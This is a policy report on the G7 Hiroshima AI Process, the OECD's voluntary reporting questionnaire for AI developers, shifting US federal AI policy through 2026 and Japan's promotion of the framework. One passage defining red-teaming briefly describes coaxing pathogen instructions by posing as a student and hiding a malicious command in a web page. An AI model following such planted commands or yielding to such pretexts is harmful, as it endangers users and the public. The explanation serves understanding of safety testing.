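# The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework and American Frontier AI Developers

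## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process is a Group of Seven (G7) initiative on advanced artificial intelligence. Japan started it in May 2023, while it held the G7 presidency, and in October the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has run the reporting framework, a public questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the code. Several American frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have filed reports. Some of them had earlier made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, but federal backing for such commitments weakened in 2025. Whether the Hiroshima process kept these companies under transparency norms shared with developers elsewhere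 depends largely on what the code and the questionnaire require, which is less than their titles suggest.

### The G7, the OECD and the Hiroshima summit

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and no power to make law. A different member holds the presidency each year, hosts the summit and largely sets the agenda. The group usually issues joint statements, which bind its members politically but not legally. Companies are free to ignore these statements unless a national parliament turns them into law.

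The OECD has more members than the G7 and a permanent staff, which the G7 lacks. It collects statistics, compares national policies and drafts standards, most of which courts do not enforce. Its members had already adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019, which the OECD (2024) describes as the first intergovernmental standard on the subject.

Generative AI prompted the Hiroshima process. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months before the G7's May 2023 summit, and the leaders wrote in their communiqué that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace". They told their ministers to set up a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (an international body that runs applied AI projects), and discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The suggested topics were governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation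 and responsible use. The leaders did not yet mention a code of conduct.

The members disagreed about how far to regulate, and the leaders accepted in the same paragraph that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". Asia News Network's *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* reported that at least six Japanese cabinet ministers had publicly promoted the use of ChatGPT, while the EU was moving towards regulation and Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT. In the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, puts Japan "in the middle ground" between promoters and regulators. Japan also had a commercial interest. *AI Diplomacy*, from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the process as part of a policy that also includes "promoting the global expansion of Japan's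 AI business". Japan therefore had good reason to want a text that both camps could sign, and such a text was likely to be loose.

### The eleven actions

On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code) and called on developers to commit to it (*Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023). The G7 offers the Code as "voluntary guidance for actions by organizations developing the most advanced AI systems". The Code sets no threshold of computing power or capability for which systems count as advanced, and companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse it.

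Actions 1 and 2 concern testing and monitoring. Under Action 1, the longest, developers should look for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life. Both their own testers and independent outsiders should test the system at several checkpoints, especially before release. The listed risks are fairly specific: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias; disinformation; and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Action 2 covers vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and includes bounties for people who report flaws.

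Actions 3 to 5 deal with disclosure and matter most for the question of shared transparency norms. Under Action 3, developers should publish "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases", with details of safety evaluations, the system's limits and the results of adversarial testing. Action 4 covers sharing information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments, civil society and academics. Under Action 5, developers should write, apply and disclose their own policies for governing AI and managing its risks.

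Action 6 covers security, in particular the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Action 7 covers watermarks and other means of identifying AI-generated content. Under the remaining four, which are broader, developers should prioritize research on reducing risks (Action 8) and systems that address problems in areas such as climate change, health and education (Action 9), support international technical standards (Action 10), and take care over data quality, personal data and intellectual property (Action 11).

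The strength of the wording varies by action. Organisations "commit" to devote attention to the risks under Action 1, "should" publish transparency reports under Action 3, and "are encouraged" to put copyright safeguards in place under Action 11. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" recur throughout. In an article, the Government of Japan acknowledges a certain level of abstraction and attributes it to the need for agreement among stakeholders with different views. Matsuo thought it a great achievement to have included any specifics at all. The Code contains no penalty, no deadline and no procedure for deciding whether a company has kept to it, so the same article overstates its force in saying that developers "must abide by" the actions.

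The G7 also meant the Code to be provisional. Companies are to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and the G7 calls the list a "living document". The content was familiar to some American developers. When the Code was published, Inflection AI endorsed it in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* because it built on the commitments that companies had made at the White House in July 2023 and extended them beyond the United States. That federal arrangement was still in place at the time, and the Code supplemented it.

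### Red-teaming, system cards and safety frameworks

Three practices come up constantly in the companies' reports, and the Code touches on all of them, though it names only the first.

Red-teaming is testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. A tester might pose as a student to coax out instructions for making a pathogen, or hide a malicious command in a web page to see whether the model follows it. Red-teaming produces a collection of failures for the developer to fix, whereas a benchmark scores the model on a fixed set of problems. Finding no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because it may only mean that these testers did not succeed with the time and access they had.

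A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and limits. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguishes system cards from model cards (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process). In the study's terms, a model card covers a model's development, performance and risks, and a system card covers a whole product, including its inputs, outputs and components. Developers use the two names loosely, and either document is an obvious way to meet Action 3.

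A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* calls this "responsible capability scaling". The company assesses the risks, sets thresholds in advance, and commits to specific safeguards at each one. It must also be ready to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are not in place. One threshold might be the point at which a model gives a novice real help in building a biological weapon, and the matching safeguards might be tighter security around the weights and filters on the model's answers. Such a policy fits under Action 5, but Action 5 does not mention thresholds or pauses, so a company could satisfy it with a much weaker document.

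A company that publishes system cards and a safety framework already does much of what the Code recommends on disclosure. A frontier developer can therefore endorse the Code with little extra work, but this also makes it harder to attribute the developer's later disclosures to the Code.

### From monitoring to self-reporting

In the Code, the G7 also committed to proposing monitoring tools "to help organizations stay accountable for the implementation of these actions". A working questionnaire based on that commitment was ready a little over fifteen months later.

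The first step was the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which digital ministers endorsed on 1 December 2023. The package had four parts: an OECD report on generative AI, a set of guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, the Code, and joint projects on problems such as disinformation (G7, 2023). The guiding principles repeat the Code's eleven headings almost word for word and add a twelfth, on responsible use and digital literacy. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the package the first on AI that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed. On monitoring, the ministers again promised a proposal and left the work to the next presidency.

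Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024. That March, the ministers met in Verona and Trento and adopted the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), which later documents call the Trento declaration. In it they resolved to introduce tools, with OECD support, for monitoring how organisations apply the Code, to foster accountability and understand the Code's "impact and effectiveness". The monitoring would cover only organisations that had voluntarily committed to the Code. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a suitable mechanism, and the OECD developed a set of questions for companies to answer about themselves.

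Companies also helped to write the questionnaire. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the task force that informed the design, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The French developer Mistral AI, Japan's NEC and NTT, and a few research bodies and non-profits also took part. The companies' involvement probably made them more willing to use the questionnaire, but it also made a very demanding one less likely.

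The OECD piloted a draft from 19 July to 6 September 2024 and received responses from 20 organisations in 10 countries, including the United States and Japan, according to its *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). (The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July.) Participants ranged from large technology companies to start-ups, universities and AI auditing firms. The G7 members decided to keep the answers confidential to encourage candour, so outsiders cannot compare them with what companies later published.

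The OECD did publish counts of what the participants wanted changed:

- 14 of the 20 wanted repetitive questions merged.
- 13 wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points or hyperlinks.
- 12 wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples.
- 9 wanted explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents".
- 6 wanted a better fit with other voluntary schemes, including the White House commitments.
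- 6 wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and 4 of these were worried about confidential information.

The OECD met some of these requests. The final version let companies use hyperlinks, which greatly affected what the reports contained. It did not set word limits, and some repetition remained. One question in the second section covers the steps an organisation takes on risks and vulnerabilities across the AI lifecycle, and another, seven questions later, covers how it addresses vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse across the AI lifecycle.

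The key terms stayed vague. According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. In answering the first question, each organisation has to explain how it defines or classifies "unreasonable risks", a term that nine pilot participants had wanted the OECD to define.

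The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, around the AI Action Summit in Paris and less than three weeks after a new US administration took office. The OECD (2025) named 13 companies that had already pledged to report. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). No European company was on the list, although several had sat on the task force. The OECD invited first reports by 15 April 2025 and accepted later ones on a rolling basis.

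### The 39 questions

The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, stayed in use until the OECD (2026) launched a shorter version 2.0 in May 2026. The first questionnaire has seven sections, and a note at the top of each lists the actions of the Code it relates to.

| Section | Questions | Actions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
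| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment on safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

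Nearly all the questions are open-ended. The first section includes the instruction "Describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" to judge whether a system is fit to leave the development stage. The second section includes the questions "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" and "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" A thorough answer to any of these could fill several pages, but a single sentence would also count since, as Bogen and colleagues note, the OECD set no page limit or fixed format.

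The OECD estimated that the form would take three to four hours to complete, depending on internal coordination. That is about five or six minutes a question, enough to summarise existing policies and paste in links but hardly enough to gather new evidence.

Many of the other questions begin "Does your organization...", and Bogen and colleagues attribute some of the answers' lack of detail to that phrasing, since a company can confirm that it has a practice without describing it. The problem is clearest in the third section. Its first question covers whether the organisation publishes documentation on its systems' capabilities and limits, how often it updates the documents, and which items from a list, such as red-teaming results, they include. A company can truthfully and completely answer that its system cards contain red-teaming results without including any of those results in its report.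 The question on training data covers whether the company provides "information about the sources of data used for the training", with the qualifier "as appropriate".

Action 1 of the Code lists the dangers that most concern frontier developers and their critics, from biological weapons to self-replicating models, but none of the questionnaire's 39 questions names any of them. A company may discuss these dangers under the general heading of risk, or it can answer every question by writing about privacy and bias instead.

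Each report covers a whole organisation, whereas Action 3 concerns each significant release. Bogen and colleagues see a benefit in institution-wide reports because they can show who in a company decides what, which documents about single models seldom do. However, this scope left respondents unsure whether to write about company policy or particular systems. Because the industry releases several models a year, a yearly report also contains little information about any one of them.

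### What the OECD does with a report

Any organisation may file a report if its home jurisdiction belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. It must answer every question and attest that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the OECD's first-round rules, the secretariat checks that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, the form has no blanks and the links work, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD then publishes the text in full, and the organisation's name and logo go on a web page under what it calls the HAIP Brand.

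The OECD repeats the point in stronger terms beside its public register of reports. It does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit, and they alone are responsible for the content. Recognition under the brand does not endorse an organisation's practices or AI systems, or certify compliance with the Code. A company that cites its listing as proof of good conduct is therefore making a claim that the OECD expressly does not make.

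OECD texts differ on whether companies must report annually. At the launch, the OECD wrote that organisations were "welcome to update their reports annually", and the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) says they are "encouraged" to do so. But the OECD rules require an organisation to complete the framework at least every 12 months, and the OECD may delist one that does not. It may also delist an organisation that ignores a request for further information, gives inaccurate answers or acts inconsistently with its own report.

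Delisting is the only sanction in the scheme, and the last two grounds are hard to use. The secretariat does not verify reports, so it has to rely on a journalist, a rival or a whistleblower to show that one is false. As for the 12-month rule, the OECD register in late November 2026 still listed SoftBank's and Preferred Networks' reports from April 2025, and neither company had a newer one there. The brand listing may work differently, but lapsed reporters stay on the public register.

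The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) draws on 20 submissions to describe approaches to each of the questionnaire's themes across organisations. Readers are left to check for themselves whether a particular company's account is true or complete.

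## How Japan promoted the framework as US federal policy changed

In 2023, the US and Japanese governments asked American developers for much the same things. US federal policy has since changed direction twice, in 2025 and 2026, while Japan has kept recruiting governments and companies to the Hiroshima process. The dates and Japanese officials' public statements give little support to the idea that Japan built the questionnaire to make up for an American retreat.

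### Federal policy from 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models before release with outside experts taking part, protect model weights, share information about risks with governments and one another, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits. Eight more companies joined in September. No agency could enforce the promises. The White House presented them as a complement to Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process, which helps explain why the commitments and the Code are similar.

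On 30 October 2023, the day the G7 leaders issued the Code, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about very large training runs and hand over their red-teaming results. Unlike the commitments and the Code, this requirement was legally binding, but companies had to report only to the government, not to the public. The Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute to develop tests for advanced models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

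President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to find and undo any actions they had taken under it that conflicted with his own policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the Biden policies as "overreaching and harmful". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also became responsible for assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome to American technology.

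Trump's revocation ended a legal duty to report confidentially to the government but left the 2023 commitments in place. The companies had said they would keep those commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House no longer pressed them to do so. The Hiroshima questionnaire could replace some of that pressure to publish, but not the legal duty, because the OECD cannot require anything of companies.

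### Federal policy in late 2026

The administration's position has changed since 2025. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a similarly capable OpenAI model. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) says the order asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that companies may decline and that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. Some of the order concerns the government's own defences, and the first two tasks that the Congressional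 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists are securing national security systems and the Defense Department's networks.

The administration completed the testing framework in August, an official told CBS News. By September the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the companies had been asked to do.

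In at least one case the government also went beyond voluntary requests. In mid-June Anthropic shut off its users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. According to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), the company said the US government had barred foreigners from using them on security grounds. The administration objects to regulating AI companies, but this restriction was far heavier than anything in the Code.

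On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with the industry after meeting executives. The guests included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On the same day Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The former AI Safety Institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November an Associated Press story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), reported that the centre's officials had recently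 been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

By late 2026, the federal government again had voluntary safety arrangements with the leading developers. The 2023 commitments had included publishing information about models, whereas the June 2026 order mainly concerns early federal access to them. Foreign governments and the public learn nothing from confidential tests under an unpublished framework. The Hiroshima process could still add to federal policy through public disclosure.

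### The Friends Group and the Partners Community

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has led the promotion of the questionnaire and also has influence inside the OECD. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the ministry, chairs the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, according to *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*, Tokyo College's report on a November 2025 event where he spoke.

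In May 2024 Japan launched the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the Hiroshima process. It had 57 countries and one region by January 2026, and 66 members by its second meeting in Tokyo that March. Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* that the ministry's August list contained 69 countries and the European Union. Most of these governments have no frontier developer of their own, but they can matter to American companies as customers and regulators. A disclosure format that 70 members recognise is worth more to a company than one that only the G7 recognises. Akinai points out, however, that a wider Friends Group does not by itself lead to more reporting.

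The Partners Community is the Friends Group's counterpart for companies and international organisations. Japan launched it at the Group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025, three weeks after the OECD opened the questionnaire. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit that belongs to the community, describes the meeting. On the first day, Prime Minister Ishiba sent a video message, Matsuo gave the keynote, and participants visited NEC and a national research institute. The community launched on the second day with 16 founding organisations. Ten more joined in October 2025, including Anthropic, Adobe and the UN Development Programme. The community had 38 members in March 2026 and 52 that October.

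Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are members too, so Japan has a standing connection with most of the large American developers. But membership is weak evidence that a company discloses anything, since the World Bank and the World Economic Forum also belong and neither develops AI. Members also do not have to agree that a voluntary code is enough. The Center for AI and Digital Policy called the process "critical progress" in June 2025, but warned G7 leaders in the same statement that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights".

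Japanese officials and academics put the most practical effort into recruiting Japanese companies. Seven filed in the first round, and Hitachi and ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company, followed. Iida acknowledged that having to write in English was a considerable burden. To reduce it, Arisa Ema's laboratory at the University of Tokyo produced a Japanese-language handbook based on interviews with companies that had already reported. An accompanying spreadsheet has template answers and spaces for the person responsible and a deadline.

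Ema also approached companies herself. Naohiro Furukawa of ABEJA said at the November 2025 event that her invitation had been a key reason for taking part. He found the exercise useful because it exposed aspects of AI governance he had overlooked, but he struggled with terms such as "unreasonable risk". Miho Naganuma of NEC took part because she expected the discussions to match future Japanese policy, and NEC wanted industry's views heard while the rules were still being designed. Ema told companies that a report does not amount to compliance with Japan's 2025 AI law, though it can help them work out what they may have to disclose.

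The recruitment drive has had mixed results. Iida said that the rise in Japanese participation had been highly praised at an OECD meeting in Paris. But the version 2.0 reports published in October 2026 included seven Japanese companies, the same number as in April 2025.

Japan also promoted the framework abroad. On 17 February 2026, the ministry and the OECD held a 55-minute session on it in New Delhi, during the week of the international AI summit there. Microsoft and Infosys, an Indian technology company, co-hosted the session, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. It covered how voluntary reporting could complement national policies and support trust across borders. Microsoft's role shows that, a year after Trump revoked Biden's order, at least one large American developer was willing to promote the framework as well as fill in the questionnaire.

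A month later the Friends Group announced an action plan for 2026 at its second Tokyo meeting. In *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process*, Terakawa (2026) sees the plan as a shift from setting principles to putting them into practice.

### Did Japan mean to hold American companies to the Code?

The questionnaire was in development before the federal retreat, so it cannot have started as a response to it. The G7 promised monitoring tools in October 2023, and the OECD finished its pilot on 6 September 2024. On 15 October, three weeks before the US presidential election, the G7's digital ministers discussed the pilot's findings and committed to advancing the framework by the end of the year. The Biden administration was a party to all of these decisions. Japan had also launched the Friends Group six months before the election.

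Several parts of the campaign came after the change of government: the Partners Community, the handbook, the New Delhi session and the 2026 action plan. Japan may have repurposed the existing framework once federal backing weakened, but its officials have not described their efforts that way in their main public statements about it.

Iida gave the fullest account, on 27 November 2025. He said the G7 created the reporting framework so that companies would effectively observe the Code and so that users, markets and policymakers could find safety information. He hoped for a virtuous cycle in which trust leads to business value, and he wanted the framework to become a global standard. His point about observing the Code comes closest of these statements to holding anyone to account, and it applies to companies in general. Takahiro Sumitomo of the Cabinet Office spoke at the same event about Japan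 being in a position to lead international discussions on AI governance. Neither official's opening remarks mentioned US policy or singled out American companies. Both repeated the government's ambition to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

*Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, is just as neutral, calling the framework "a direct outcome" of the Hiroshima process.

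Japan relies on the United States for its defence and would gain little by announcing that it was supervising American companies because their own government would not, so its silence on this is weak evidence about its motives. Still, its stated aims explain its actions well enough. Japan probably would not have put so much work into spreadsheets for Japanese firms if it had mainly wanted to constrain OpenAI or Google, but that work makes sense if it wanted international influence and a favourable market for its own companies. Keeping American developers inside shared norms looks more like a welcome side effect, since a global standard without them would not be worth much.

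### The Trump administration inside the G7

The administration has been hostile to some international efforts on AI. In February 2025, days after the OECD launched the questionnaire, the US declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. America's AI Action Plan, published that July, listed the G7 and the OECD among the bodies that had proposed ways of governing AI, and said that too many such efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. The plan did not name the Hiroshima process, but its description fits the Code closely.

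Within the G7, however, the US has accepted texts that support the Hiroshima process. At the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders agreed on a statement about AI and prosperity with Trump "fully on board", according to the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group. An annex on helping businesses adopt AI included a plan to "leverage the outcomes" of the Hiroshima process to foster trust. The Research Group calculated that only 17% of the statement's commitments recognised any risks.

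In December 2025 the G7's digital ministers recognised the reporting framework's role in building user trust and "the interest in its continued uptake". They also asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. This was a mild endorsement, and in the quoted passage the ministers did not ask any company to file a report.

The G7 ministers were more positive about the framework when they met in Paris on 29 May 2026. The US took part, and the meeting adopted a joint declaration, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministers praised the revision of the questionnaire and welcomed the action plan and the expansion of the Friends Group to more developing countries.

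American support therefore consists mostly of assent to joint texts. The administration does not appear to have publicly endorsed the Hiroshima process on its own or urged American companies to report. It has not tried to stop the process either, perhaps because the process requires nothing of the US government and the G7 now presents it largely as a way to encourage AI adoption. In June 2026, the leaders' discussions of frontier models at Evian, France, turned to the more pressing issue of access. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that they considered a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. Other G7 members, including Japan, now had to worry about getting access to those models as well as information about them.

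American companies have also made international commitments without their government. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI joined six governments, including Canada and France, in a declaration on AI safety. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) credits the Hiroshima process as one of several earlier efforts that contributed to it. Neither the US nor Japan was on the initial list of governments, although the Japanese developer Sakana AI signed. Japan's role therefore looks less essential, since American developers were evidently willing to pledge transparency in a forum that Japan did not lead.

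### The October 2026 chair's statement

The G7's digital ministers met again online on 20 October 2026, with France presiding. All the members, including the US, took part, as did the OECD. The next day, Japan's communications ministry published the results with a provisional translation of the chair's statement on the security of frontier models, which Akinai summarised.

The statement covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. It also covers misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. These risks are much closer to those in the Code's first action than to those in the original questionnaire. The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release.

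The statement says G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding frontier risks and incidents and sharing information about them. It recommends drawing on existing work, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. It lists the Hiroshima reporting framework as a useful source, along with an international network of bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI, an OECD working party and several standards organisations. Because companies answer the framework's questionnaire only about once a year, it can provide background for this effort but is poorly suited to sharing urgent news about an incident.

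A chair's statement is also weaker than the declaration ministers had adopted in May. It is the presiding country's account of a meeting, so the presence of an American delegation does not prove that the US agreed with every line.

Hisayuki Fujii, Japan's communications minister, told the meeting that the Hiroshima process was a common foundation for AI governance and had to respond nimbly to new risks. He offered to cooperate on risk assessment and information sharing, use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values, and work with like-minded and developing countries on trustworthy AI. The ministry's summary of his remarks again contained nothing specific about American companies.

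Akinai argues that Japan gained from the decision to build on existing work, because a new institution would have reopened the contest over who designs and leads it. That contest may still happen, since Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had talked to his international counterparts about creating an organisation for AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In the October statement, the ministers considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate digital, cybersecurity, financial and foreign-policy channels when a serious development in frontier AI affects several of them, but they did not decide to create it.

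## Three views of what the framework achieves

Supporters and critics of the reporting framework mostly agree that it should continue, but they expect different things from it. Japanese officials and the OECD staff who run it hope that public reporting will become normal for AI developers. Companies mainly value having a single format that many governments recognise. Critics doubt that a company's unchecked description of itself can constrain the company. Some people hold more than one of these views, but the views have different implications for American developers. A norm could still influence a company after its own government had lost interest, while a convenient format might not.

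### Reporting as a norm

The case for a lasting norm rests on the virtuous cycle that Iida described in November 2025. A company publishes a report under a code agreed by the G7 governments. Customers, investors, officials and researchers can then read it and ask questions. If the answers satisfy them, they trust the company more and are more willing to buy from it or invest in it. Competitors see the benefit and publish their own reports, and earlier participants submit better ones.

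Once the cycle is running, none of these steps needs government pressure, so the norm could outlast a change of policy in Washington. A president who revoked an executive order still could not easily stop a Japanese bank from asking an American supplier how it tests its models. This point about the United States follows from Iida's account, though he did not make it himself. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, came close to making it at the same event. According to Tokyo College, she compared the situation to the early spread of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and said that organisations using AI increasingly treat their safety responsibilities as a given.

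Her colleague Keita Azuma argued at a January event in Washington that policymakers and developers need shared global references (transcript in Brookings, *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He wanted clearer definitions so that the reports would mean more to the public and market trust would become an incentive for openness. He also thought that countries with little AI industry could use the framework as a guide to adopting the technology safely.

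The Tokyo researchers who helped Japanese companies to report are more cautious. Ema told the November audience that a report does not create trust by itself but is one of the conditions for earning it. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, recommends treating a report as "credit for transparency efforts". The researchers hope that the framework will lead to a de facto standard for disclosure. Their article for the OECD's website, *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, calls the framework a "cultural intervention" and a promising model for bottom-up governance. In the foreword to their 2025 handbook for companies, they hope that organisations will treat AI governance "not as paperwork, but as a living culture".

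Ema and colleagues want the framework to be lenient. A company may answer "not applicable" or admit that it has not yet dealt with a problem, and Ema expects the company to improve from year to year. When the researchers showed a sample ranking of companies at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simplistic scores could put companies off and that external audits might work better outside the framework. Their approach assumes that companies will report more once they are used to reporting, but companies could also get used to writing vague reports.

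Reporting might change how a company works internally even if few outsiders read the reports. Emily McReynolds of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, has worked at four companies during the recent rapid advances in AI. She said in Washington that she and her colleagues had often wished for a reporting standard like this one to support them when they argued internally for a particular practice. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also promotes the framework as a way for companies to build internal capacity.

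The OECD wants to make outside scrutiny easier. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director there, told the Washington event about plans to link the reports to two OECD databases: a catalogue of more than 750 tools for trustworthy AI and a monitor of AI incidents covered in the press. Readers might then be able to compare a company's account of its risk management with reported incidents. Plonk thought voluntary procedures were important because she doubted that countries would reach a global consensus on AI governance. In May 2026 the OECD described the questionnaire as the only global framework for companies to report on their efforts to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. The lack of a rival should help a reporting norm to take hold, though it is not evidence that such a norm already exists.

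The commercial part of the cycle has the least evidence behind it. Muneki Nemoto of NTT said in Tokyo that enquiries from institutional investors had increased, but he connected this with NTT's publicity for its AI work, such as talks at events, and not specifically with its report. Phil Dawson works for Armilla AI, an insurer of AI risks, so he is the kind of reader the cycle depends on. He said in Washington that frameworks like this one help insurers because they get companies to collect information in one place, but that some contained too little detail about particular systems and sectors for his purposes. As examples of what Armilla asks applicants about, he gave a certificate from the International Organization for Standardization and a US government risk framework, not a Hiroshima report.

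The norm had also not spread far by then. Shatakratu Sahu of the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum said that in two years of following AI governance in India, he had not come across the Hiroshima framework as the "go to" voluntary scheme. He thought Indian companies might adopt it if it helped them win government contracts. That incentive would be much more familiar than public trust, and a government would have to provide it.

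### One format for many governments

Companies tend to claim less for the framework. Business at OECD (2025), which represents business federations at the OECD, issued a statement on 14 April 2025, the day before the first reports were due. It called the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. It argued that a common format can make it easier to compare how companies reduce risks and to spread good practices. Business at OECD also supports "regulatory interoperability", which means that countries' rules fit together well enough for companies to operate across them without starting again in each country.

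Without a common format, a developer that sells in Tokyo, Paris and Sacramento might have to describe the same red-teaming programme three times, using three definitions of risk. Goldman (2026), in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, calls this kind of fragmentation "the real threat". Goldman is the chief ethical and humane use officer at Salesforce, an American business software company that was among the first to report and later contributed to version 2.0 of the questionnaire. She argues that a common language is more urgent because AI agents can make purchases and decisions without a person approving each step. An agent may depend on a model from one company, servers from another and software from a third, so if something goes wrong, it may be unclear which company was responsible for preventing it.

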